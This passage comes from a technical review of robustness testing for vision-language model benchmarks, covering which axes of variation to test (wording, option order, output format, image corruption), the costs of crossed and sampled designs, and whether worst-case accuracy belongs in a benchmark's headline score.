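Their study also gives some evidence on image order, which can vary only in items with several images. They showed models two pictures side by side, asked which one had a certain property, and then swapped the pictures, so that the correct answer changed from "Left" to "Right". They report that models answered inconsistently after such rearrangements.

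But a model that always picks option A would also fail after the swap, and reordering the options would already reveal that fault. An evaluator can separate the two faults by testing each picture order with both option orders. A model that always picks A is right for one of the two option orders in each picture order. A model that always picks the left-hand picture is right for both option orders in one picture order and for neither in the other.

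### Which axes to include

The table applies the four tests to each axis.

| Axis | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | Include | Rewording changes many answers even when average accuracy stays the same. |
| Instruction wording | Include neutral versions only | Instructions with hints or personas can give a model a good reason to answer differently. |
| Prompt layout | Include two or three common layouts | New labels can reverse rankings, though some of these failures are really about output format. |
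| Option order | Include if there are options | Strong models still change some answers, and the content stays the same. |
| Option sets | Include for counting; check elsewhere | Rephrasing a number is safe, but new options can test a different fact. |
| Number of correct options | Report separately | The task becomes harder for people too. |
| Output format | Include, with the share of valid outputs | Other software needs a fixed format, and requesting one can also lower accuracy. |
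| Image degradation | Include a few settings | Noise and compression are common, but most mild settings cost a point or less. |
| Geometry and resolution | Include resizing; check flips and rotations for each question | Software resizes nearly every image, while flips can change the answer. |
| Markers | Include for items that have them | Marker style can reorder models, and no style is best for all of them. |
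| Distracting content | Include | Some models resist blur and noise as well as before but are easier to distract. |
| Answer-changing edits | Report separately | They catch models that keep an answer without using the image. |
| Text as an image | Include for items with a lot of text | People send screenshots, and some models skip the working on them. |
| Image order | Try on items with several images | It affects answers but may overlap with option order. |
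| Repeated runs | Always include | Without them, random changes look like effects of the other axes. |

The conclusion about layout is the least certain. The rank reversals come from small open-weight models, and a benchmark with open-ended answers has no option labels or option order to vary.

Open-ended answers usually require a judge model, though, and the judge's own prompt can affect the ranking. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 versions of the prompt for a judge comparing four text-only models. The ranking changed in 36% of the versions. They had picked models of similar ability, so some of these changes were probably between models that were nearly tied.

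### Crossing the axes or varying one at a time

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 4 prompts, 4 option orders, 3 output formats and 6 image conditions, including the default on each axis. A fully crossed design runs every combination:

$$1{,}000 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 6 = 288{,}000 \text{ calls per model.}$$

A one-at-a-time design runs the default and then changes a single axis in each further setting:

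$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 5) = 14{,}000 \text{ calls per model.}$$

The second design, which makes one change at a time, takes about a twentieth as much compute, but it misses interactions, in which the effect of one change depends on another. Suppose a model scores 60% by default, 58% with a different prompt and 57% when it has to answer in JSON. If the two effects added up, it would score 55% with both changes. If it instead scores 30%, the 25-point difference is due to an interaction, which this design can't detect because it never tests both changes together.

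*DARE* contains interactions of this kind because Sterz and colleagues tested some kinds of variation in combination. On counting questions, the standard deviation of LLaVA 1.6's accuracy across the three prompts was 8 points when the model answered with a letter and 20 points when it answered in JSON. Testing the prompts only with letter answers would have made the model look much more stable.

The same results show an even larger interaction, but it is doubtful. When GPT-4 had to answer counting questions correctly with all three sets of options, its score fell by 1.5 points with letters and 29.2 with JSON. The 1.5 may be an error, because with letters the score fell by more than 20 points on both ordering and trick questions.

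Some kinds of variation can't be combined. Sterz and colleagues did not combine different sets of options with different numbers of correct options, because their question writers supplied at most four correct ones. A question with four correct options would use all of them, leaving none to make a different set.

Full crossing works well when a test is small and its images are easy to make. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) asked models whether a faint pattern was visible. It combined every contrast level with every pattern frequency and every wording of the question, using ten computer-generated images for each combination. This design can show whether wording matters more for some patterns than for others.

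Testing every possibility on even a single axis can take many model calls. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) used 120 option orders for each of 53 chart questions, or 6,360 calls for every combination of prompt and test. No question had more than five options, so rotating them would have taken at most 265 calls per combination.

Full crossing also makes worst-case accuracy useless, because that score falls as variants are added. A model that errs at random 2% of the time would get an item right in all 288 combinations only 0.3% of the time. An evaluator who runs full crossing should still calculate worst-case accuracy over a small set of combinations chosen in advance.

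### Random and fractional designs

In a fractional design, the evaluator runs only a selected part of the full crossing. In the example, 24 of the 288 combinations are enough to include every pair of settings at least once, such as each prompt with each output format. This is the minimum, because the 4 prompts and 6 image conditions alone form 24 pairs. The design requires 24,000 calls. But if one combination scores unusually low, several pairs could explain it, and the evaluator needs a few more runs to find out which one does.

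A random design chooses the combinations by chance. One example is the text-only benchmark *SEAM* (2024), which is unrelated to the vision-language benchmark of the same name. It lists the possible values of each prompt setting and draws from them at random to build each of several test sets.

With 14 random combinations per item, the example would take 14,000 calls, the same as the one-at-a-time design. Each prompt would appear in about 3,500 calls, compared with 1,000 for each alternative prompt in the one-at-a-time design. Each pair of prompt and output format would appear in about 1,170 calls. The standard error of an interaction between two prompts and two formats would be roughly 3 points, so the 25-point interaction would be obvious, but a 3-point one would not.

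A single failure has no clear cause when several settings differ from the default at once, so the evaluator has to estimate each setting's effect statistically from all the answers. Random draws also give different models different tests unless the evaluator reuses the same draws for every model.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate how many random prompt variations an evaluation needs. If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points across prompts, the average over 16 random prompts has a standard error of 1 point from the choice of prompts. Halving that error takes four times as many prompts.

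*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) is a large dataset of text-only models' answers to prompts that vary in several ways at once, such as delimiters, option labels and instruction wording. Evaluators could use data like this to find out which kinds of variation interact before paying for a crossed test of their own.

A benchmark can also cross only the axes that seem likely to interact. Completing the grid of 4 prompts and 3 output formats adds six settings to the 14 one-at-a-time settings, for a total of 20,000 calls. *DARE* suggests that this pair is a good place to start.

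### What existing benchmarks spend

VLM-RobustBench by Saxena and colleagues requires 189,135 calls per model (135 settings on 1,401 items), and *Humanity's First Exam* requires 3,264 (544 prompts, six times each). The larger test requires 58 times as many calls but changes only the image, so it can't show whether rerunning the same prompt or rewording the question would change a model's answer.

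The number of calls is only a rough guide to the price, because some models write far more than others before answering. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 reasoning tokens per call, or about 0.7 million over the whole benchmark, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 13,775 per call, or about 45 million. The comparison is approximate because companies count tokens differently. VLM-RobustBench requires 189,135 calls, which would take about 2.6 billion reasoning tokens at Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rate. Its main results come from models that answered directly, which kept the cost down.

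Human checks are fairly inexpensive, and the evaluator pays for them only once. Kelly and colleagues report a median time of 1.5 minutes per question for their original candidates. At that pace, and at the $12 an hour that Sterz and colleagues paid their annotators, the 1,632 answers needed to test people on the variants in *Humanity's First Exam* would cost about $500, not counting fees and grading time.

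Repeated runs multiply the cost of everything else, so it helps to know when to stop. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a rule for this. The evaluator runs 100 random items ten times each and compares two quantities. One is the average variance between runs of the same item, $E[\sigma_i^2]$. The other is the variance between the items' average scores, $\text{Var}(\bar x)$. The number of runs $K$ is large enough when

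$$\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{K} \ll \text{Var}(\bar x).$$

Suppose a model always gets 70% of the items right, always gets 20% wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 10%. The variance between runs is 0.025 and the variance between items is 0.1625, so even one run nearly satisfies the rule. With 1,000 items, the standard error of the average score is 1.4 points after one run. More runs could not reduce it below 1.3 points.

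This rule suits only average accuracy. Calculating pass^4 requires at least four runs of each prompt, and the score is meant to detect the unstable 10% of items.

### Estimating many prompts from few calls

Evaluators can also run a small part of the full test and predict the rest. Maia Polo and colleagues developed a method called PromptEval that estimates a model's accuracy with each of many prompts. It uses item response theory, which also underlies many standardised exams for people. In its simplest form, the probability that the model gets item $i$ right with prompt $j$ is

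$$P(s_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is higher for prompts that work better and $\beta_i$ is higher for harder items. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a small number of prompt-item pairs at random, so that each prompt and each item appears about equally often.
2. Run these pairs, score the answers, and find the values of $\theta$ and $\beta$ that fit them best.
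3. For each prompt, use the real results where they exist and the predicted probabilities for all other items. Their average is the prompt's estimated accuracy.
4. Sort these estimates to find, for example, the median or the accuracy that only 5% of the prompts fall below.

On MMLU, this method gave accurate estimates for 100 prompt templates with the same amount of computation as running two templates in full. Versions that also used features of the prompt, such as whether it contains line breaks, were usually more accurate. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) had already used a similar approach to predict scores with new prompts, on 750 items and 15 instruction templates.

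If PromptEval worked as well for the 288 combinations in the example, 2,000 to 4,000 calls could replace 288,000. But Maia Polo and colleagues tested it only on text. They also found that it takes more calls to estimate the extremes than the median. The low extreme matters most for knowing how badly a model can do.

In their full runs of 15 open-weight models on MMLU, accuracy averaged over all 57 subjects varied little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, though, the gap between the best and worst template was around 10 points for most models, which estimating only the overall average would have missed.

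PromptEval also can't show whether a model keeps its answer to a particular item when the prompt changes. The simple formula gives each prompt a single value of $\theta$ for all items, so gains on some items can hide losses on others. To measure worst-case accuracy, the evaluator has to run the same items with each prompt.

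## The argument for making robustness part of the main score

A benchmark can test every axis and still leave the results out of the number that people quote. Sterz and colleagues called for "the systematic addition of robustness evaluations" to research on vision-language models, but even they report ordinary accuracy first and most of their robustness results separately. The case for putting robustness into the main score itself needs five premises:

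1. Users vary their inputs in ways that a fixed test does not.
2. This variation matters enough to change which model looks better, or whether a model is fit for a task.
3. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the effect.
4. Evaluators can measure it fairly at a bearable cost.
5. Separate robustness tests are not enough, because developers optimise and report the main score.

The first four arguments support testing robustness, but only the fifth supports including it in the main score, and it has the least evidence.

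### Do the test variations resemble real ones?

Sterz and colleagues argue that a model has to cope with variation in real use, for example because other software needs its answers in a particular format. Princeton University researchers make a similar point about agents in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which they sent to the US standards institute NIST. In their tests, agents often handled real faults such as timeouts well but failed when someone worded the same request differently.

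People phrase questions differently and send pictures of uneven quality, but it is less certain that benchmarks test the same variations users produce. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that VLMs were fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because such images are frequent in their training data, so it concentrated on corruptions that affected them more, such as noise, blur and snow. That choice makes sense for studying weaknesses, but an average over corruptions chosen for their harm overstates how much performance a typical user would lose.

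Evaluators can make variations more realistic by sampling them from real use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), recommends prompts and tasks that are as close to real use as is practical. But a general benchmark can't match every application, so some variations may still be unrealistic for a given use. This affects a worst-case score more than an average, because the model can fail an item on the basis of one unrealistic variant even if it got all the others right.

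### Will the effect disappear as models improve?

The main evidence that harmless changes can alter how models rank comes from Rosenthal et al. and Feng et al. The Princeton researchers are more concerned with whether a system suits its intended use. They write that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough if a person checks its work, but not if it acts alone.

Most of the rank reversals come from models that are now old or small, so the effect may be shrinking. Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that modern models are more robust to prompt templates than people believed, and newer results support this. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) is a text-only study of whether models attend first to a living being or to an object. A language model reworded its 285 prompts, and two judges rejected any rewording that changed the task or sounded unnatural. Rewording the remaining 262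 caused no statistically reliable shift in four recent models. *TRIAD* (2026), a test of how models handle ambiguous input, found that removing the answer options had a far larger effect than changing the prompt, and so left small paraphrase effects out of its main results.

Both findings concern overall rates, which can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. There is also evidence against the trend. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most of its text-only models did worse on paraphrased questions across six benchmarks. The Princeton researchers compared 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy rose steadily while their combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability barely improved. Because that measure is a combination, robustness to rewording alone might have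 improved faster.

The newest results for images show rapid progress. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable's score for getting a whole family of four questions right in all 16 runs rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. That still leaves about a quarter of the score to gain on questions that most people find easy. For the best models, neutral rewording probably has only a small effect now, but changing the picture still has a substantial one, at least on these tasks.

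### How much does accuracy already reveal?

HELM Lite dropped its robustness scores partly because robustness may simply follow accuracy, which would make measuring it separately a waste of money. Kelly and colleagues argue instead that high accuracy on a single try hides large differences in reliability. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try but by 29.4 points when all 16 runs in a family must succeed.

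They acknowledge that some widening is expected, because a family fails if any of its 16 runs fails. The distribution of errors determines how much of the 29.4 points comes from this compounding alone. The table compares the actual scores with three simple predictions.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, actual | 97.8% | 91.2% | 6.6 points |
| Whole family, if a prompt always gets the same result | 91% | 69% | 22 points |
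| Whole family, from the scores for four runs at one prompt | 90% | 59% | 31 points |
| Whole family, if all 16 runs were independent | 70% | 23% | 47 points |
| Whole family, actual | 92.4% | 63.0% | 29.4 points |

The first prediction is accuracy to the fourth power. It assumes that a model either always or never answers a given prompt correctly, and that failures on the four prompts are unrelated. This prediction alone gives a gap of 22 points, about three quarters of the actual gap.

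The second prediction starts from the share of prompts that a model gets right in all four runs. That share is 97.5% for Astra, almost the same as its accuracy, but 87.8% for Opus, 3.4 points below its accuracy. Opus varies more from run to run, which adds about 9 points to the predicted gap and brings it to 31. The real gap is slightly smaller because Opus's failures fall in the same families a little more often. So the family score contains about 7 points of net new information about these two models, and the other 22 are the accuracy gap magnified.

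Across all 18 models, accuracy to the fourth power comes within about 7 points of the family score and is usually a few points too high. Only 2 of the 153 pairs of models change order between the two scores, and the models in each of those pairs are less than 2 points apart on both. Someone who only wants to know which model is best on *Humanity's First Exam* learns almost nothing new from the family score.

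The family score still has value, because nobody could have known in advance that the fourth power was the right rule. The gap would have stayed at 6.6 points if all of a model's errors had fallen in the same few families on every run, and it would have been 47 if every run had been independent. The family score also separates strong models more clearly. If we treat the two models' errors as independent, the gap between Opus and Astra is 2.2 times its margin of error on single runs and 3.4 times on families.

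Accuracy on clean images doesn't reliably predict how well a model handles corrupted ones. Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate model on Bench-C's clean images, also lost the most accuracy on the corrupted ones. Which model is most robust also depends on the measure. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Falcon2 had the smallest drop in accuracy, while mPLUG-Owl3 kept the same answer most often.

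*Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that randomly removing a substantial share of the image tokens often hardly changed scores on the object-presence test POPE, which is another reason not to rely on accuracy. Either the tokens were redundant, or the questions needed only a rough impression of the picture, or the models could guess from the text. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, and only under the first would a model that uses fine detail be robust to losing some of it.

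The third premise therefore needs weakening. Accuracy often predicts which model will do best under variation, and sometimes roughly how well. It doesn't show which changes cause a model to fail, or whether the model will fail again on the next try.

### Would one agreed format be fairer?

Using one layout for every model would make scores reproducible, and a conventional layout avoids many of the strangest failures. But layout could still affect how models rank, because the same format can suit some models much better than others. *ARCH-B* (2026), an architecture test with 354 four-option questions, required every model to answer in one form. Most of the 25 models gave a valid response more than 94% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 24%. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore couldn't have scored above 24% even if it had known every answer.

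Another remedy is to test each model with the prompt that suits it best. The International Network supports this when the goal is to find out what a model can do, since a poorly suited prompt gives little evidence of its abilities. In its guide, the Network also warns evaluators against tuning prompts on the questions they use for the final score.

Rosenthal and colleagues tried this with their 48 layouts. They found each model's best layout on one dataset and used it on the others. On A-OKVQA, this raised accuracy over the standard layout by about 22 points on average, but almost all of the gain came from three models that did very badly with the standard layout. On the other datasets, the average change was between −1.0 and +0.7 points. They also had the models choose their own layouts. Six of the seven chose well, with average ranks between 5 and 14 out of 48, but Phi-4's choice had an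 average rank of 34.

Tuning the prompt makes evaluation fairer by removing the worst failures. However, the resulting score measures how well the model works for someone who has tuned its prompt, and most users haven't. Accuracy with the best prompt and accuracy across ordinary prompts are both useful, and neither can replace the other.

A robustness test can also be unfair if its variants are faulty. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), a language model wrote the paraphrases and occasionally added or left out information. Automatic cleaning and repeated attempts did not fix every case, so some of the measured drop may come from errors in the paraphrases rather than from the model being tested. Filtering helps, and it need not remove many variants. The two judges in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* rejected only 8% of the rewordings.

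Errors in the answer key are a related problem. The Princeton researchers found that these errors distorted their reliability measures more than accuracy, especially the measures of whether an agent can predict its own failures. A strict score is also sensitive to these errors, because one wrong reference answer makes a model fail the whole family.

Whether this testing is practical depends mostly on the number of variants. NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit includes 20 prompts for multiple-choice questions and 20 for mathematics, and a later version of its documentation recommends 8 runs per prompt on a tight budget and 16 for steadier results. Using all 20 multiple-choice prompts would take 160 answers per question even at 8 runs each. *Humanity's First Exam* needs only six answers per prompt. The International Network leaves open whether versions of an evaluation that use fewer resources count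 as good practice, so there is no agreed minimum.

### Do developers follow the main score?

The last premise is that developers would build more robust models if the main score included robustness. Developers rarely reported robustness tests for the models in VHELM's survey, and the Princeton researchers write that today's benchmark evaluations measure accuracy almost exclusively. They want NIST to treat reliability as a theme throughout its guidelines, not as an "optional add-on". All of this is evidence that people neglect separate tests, but it isn't evidence for the premise.

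MMBench is the closest thing to an experiment on whether including robustness in the main score makes models more robust. Its main score has required robustness to the order of answer options since 2023, and models have become less sensitive to that order. But they have also improved at nearly everything else, so the scoring rule may have had no effect.

If developers follow the main score, they may train on the published variations. That would serve the score's purpose if it made models robust in general, but a model could learn to handle 20 published prompts and still fail on a new one. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions still did worse when a valid instruction used phrasing they had not seen in training.

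Benchmark makers can keep some variants secret. Kelly and colleagues published 28 of their 136 families and kept the rest private. The public part ranks models almost exactly as the full set does (a rank correlation of 0.97), so outsiders can still run a useful version of the test. An evaluator could also draw new variants for each round of testing, though this makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

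Some ways of raising a robustness score would help users directly. *Same Question, Different Answers* found that a model can recover much of the knowledge it fails to use reliably by paraphrasing the question and drawing on its answers to several versions. A developer who built this into a product to raise its score would also give users more consistent answers, although each answer would take more computation.

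### Three ways to report robustness

A combined score can hide what went wrong. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) tests models that produce several kinds of output. Its main score counts a missing output as zero, so a low score could mean either wrong answers or missing ones. The benchmark therefore has a second score that checks only whether the right kinds of output are present.

Suppose model X answers 90% of questions correctly when it replies with a letter and 0% when it has to use JSON. Model Y answers 75% correctly in each format, and 70% of the questions correctly in both. Worst-case accuracy is 0% for X and 70% for Y. That ranking is right for a programmer who needs both formats, but X is better for someone who only reads the letters, so the choice of which score to report determines which of them can rely on the benchmark's ranking.

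| Form | Models X and Y | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case headline | 0% and 70% | *Humanity's First Exam*, MMBench | Hides the cause of a failure |
| Second number beside accuracy | 90% / 0% and 75% / 70% | *ZeroBench*, *Sci-Rho*, *TRIAD* | People can quote only the first number |
| Profile by axis | Separate results for letters and JSON | *DARE*, VLM-RobustBench | Gives no single ranking |

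*Humanity's First Exam* ranks models by their family score, a worst-case measure, so a model can't reach the top by being right most of the time. However, Kelly and colleagues use the term "main metric" for the gap between how often a model solves a family at least once and how often it solves it every time. That gap would be a poor main score for other benchmarks, because a model that never gives a right answer has a gap of zero. It works here only because nearly every model solves nearly every family at least once.

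A strict main score also works better for easy questions than for hard ones. *ZeroBench* is a set of visual questions chosen because the leading models failed them. At its release, the best score for answering a question correctly in all five tries was 0%, so every model would have tied under that score. A year later, the best score was 6% on that measure and 19% for at least one correct answer in five tries.

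Some benchmarks already report a second score beside accuracy. The ZeroBench leaderboard lists the five-out-of-five score in its own column, and the UK government's library of evaluations includes the same measure, so anyone who runs ZeroBench with that library can report both. *Sci-Rho* (2026) does something similar for science problems with pictures. It generates ten versions of each of 606 problems in each of seven languages, 42,420 in all, and reports average-case and worst-case accuracy.

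*TRIAD* reports accuracy on single questions and on groups of related questions, where a group counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. The groups vary in size and the questions vary in their number of options, so *TRIAD* calculates the score for random guessing from the actual groups. Other benchmarks with groups of different sizes should do the same, because a random guesser is much more likely to get every answer right in a group of two than in a group of five.

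NVIDIA's second number is a consistency rate, the share of answer pairs that agree. Answers of A, A and C give one matching pair out of three, or 33%. Like other measures of consistency, this rate is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

Feng and colleagues recommend a milder change: keeping a standard marker style and also reporting the average over a few others. An average is less sensitive to one odd variant than a worst-case score, but it hides more, because a model that fails completely in one of five styles can still average 80%.

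Robustness can be reported as a profile, with separate results for each axis of variation. *DARE* does this for prompts, option sets, output formats and the number of correct options. Saxena and colleagues cover only image changes, but in more detail. They report the largest drop overall, the largest drop at mild strength, and the share of mild changes that lower the score by no more than one point. An engineer can act on this detail, but a buyer comparing 20 models will probably look for a single column to sort by.

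### What standards bodies have recommended

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on its draft guidelines until March 31, 2026. The draft focused on capabilities, but NIST noted in it that many of the practices also apply to robustness and described measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers went further, proposing that reports give separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. These scores form a profile, though its dimensions are broader than the axes of a vision-language benchmark.

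The International Network's guide of July 2026 recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and leaves the choice to the evaluator. It comes closest to rejecting the idea of a single main score, and is a serious alternative to the five-premise argument. If the right score depends on the purpose, no benchmark maker can choose it for everyone, and there is no more reason to make robustness the main score than accuracy.

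That settles the matter for an evaluator with one known use. The maker of a public benchmark doesn't know who will read the results, which is a reason to report both accuracy and worst-case accuracy and publish the profile behind them. A developer could still quote only the higher number, but the leaderboard would show both. Its maker also has to decide which one to sort by. Worst-case accuracy makes sense for easy questions with carefully checked variants, while accuracy is safer for hard questions or variants that nobody has tested on people.
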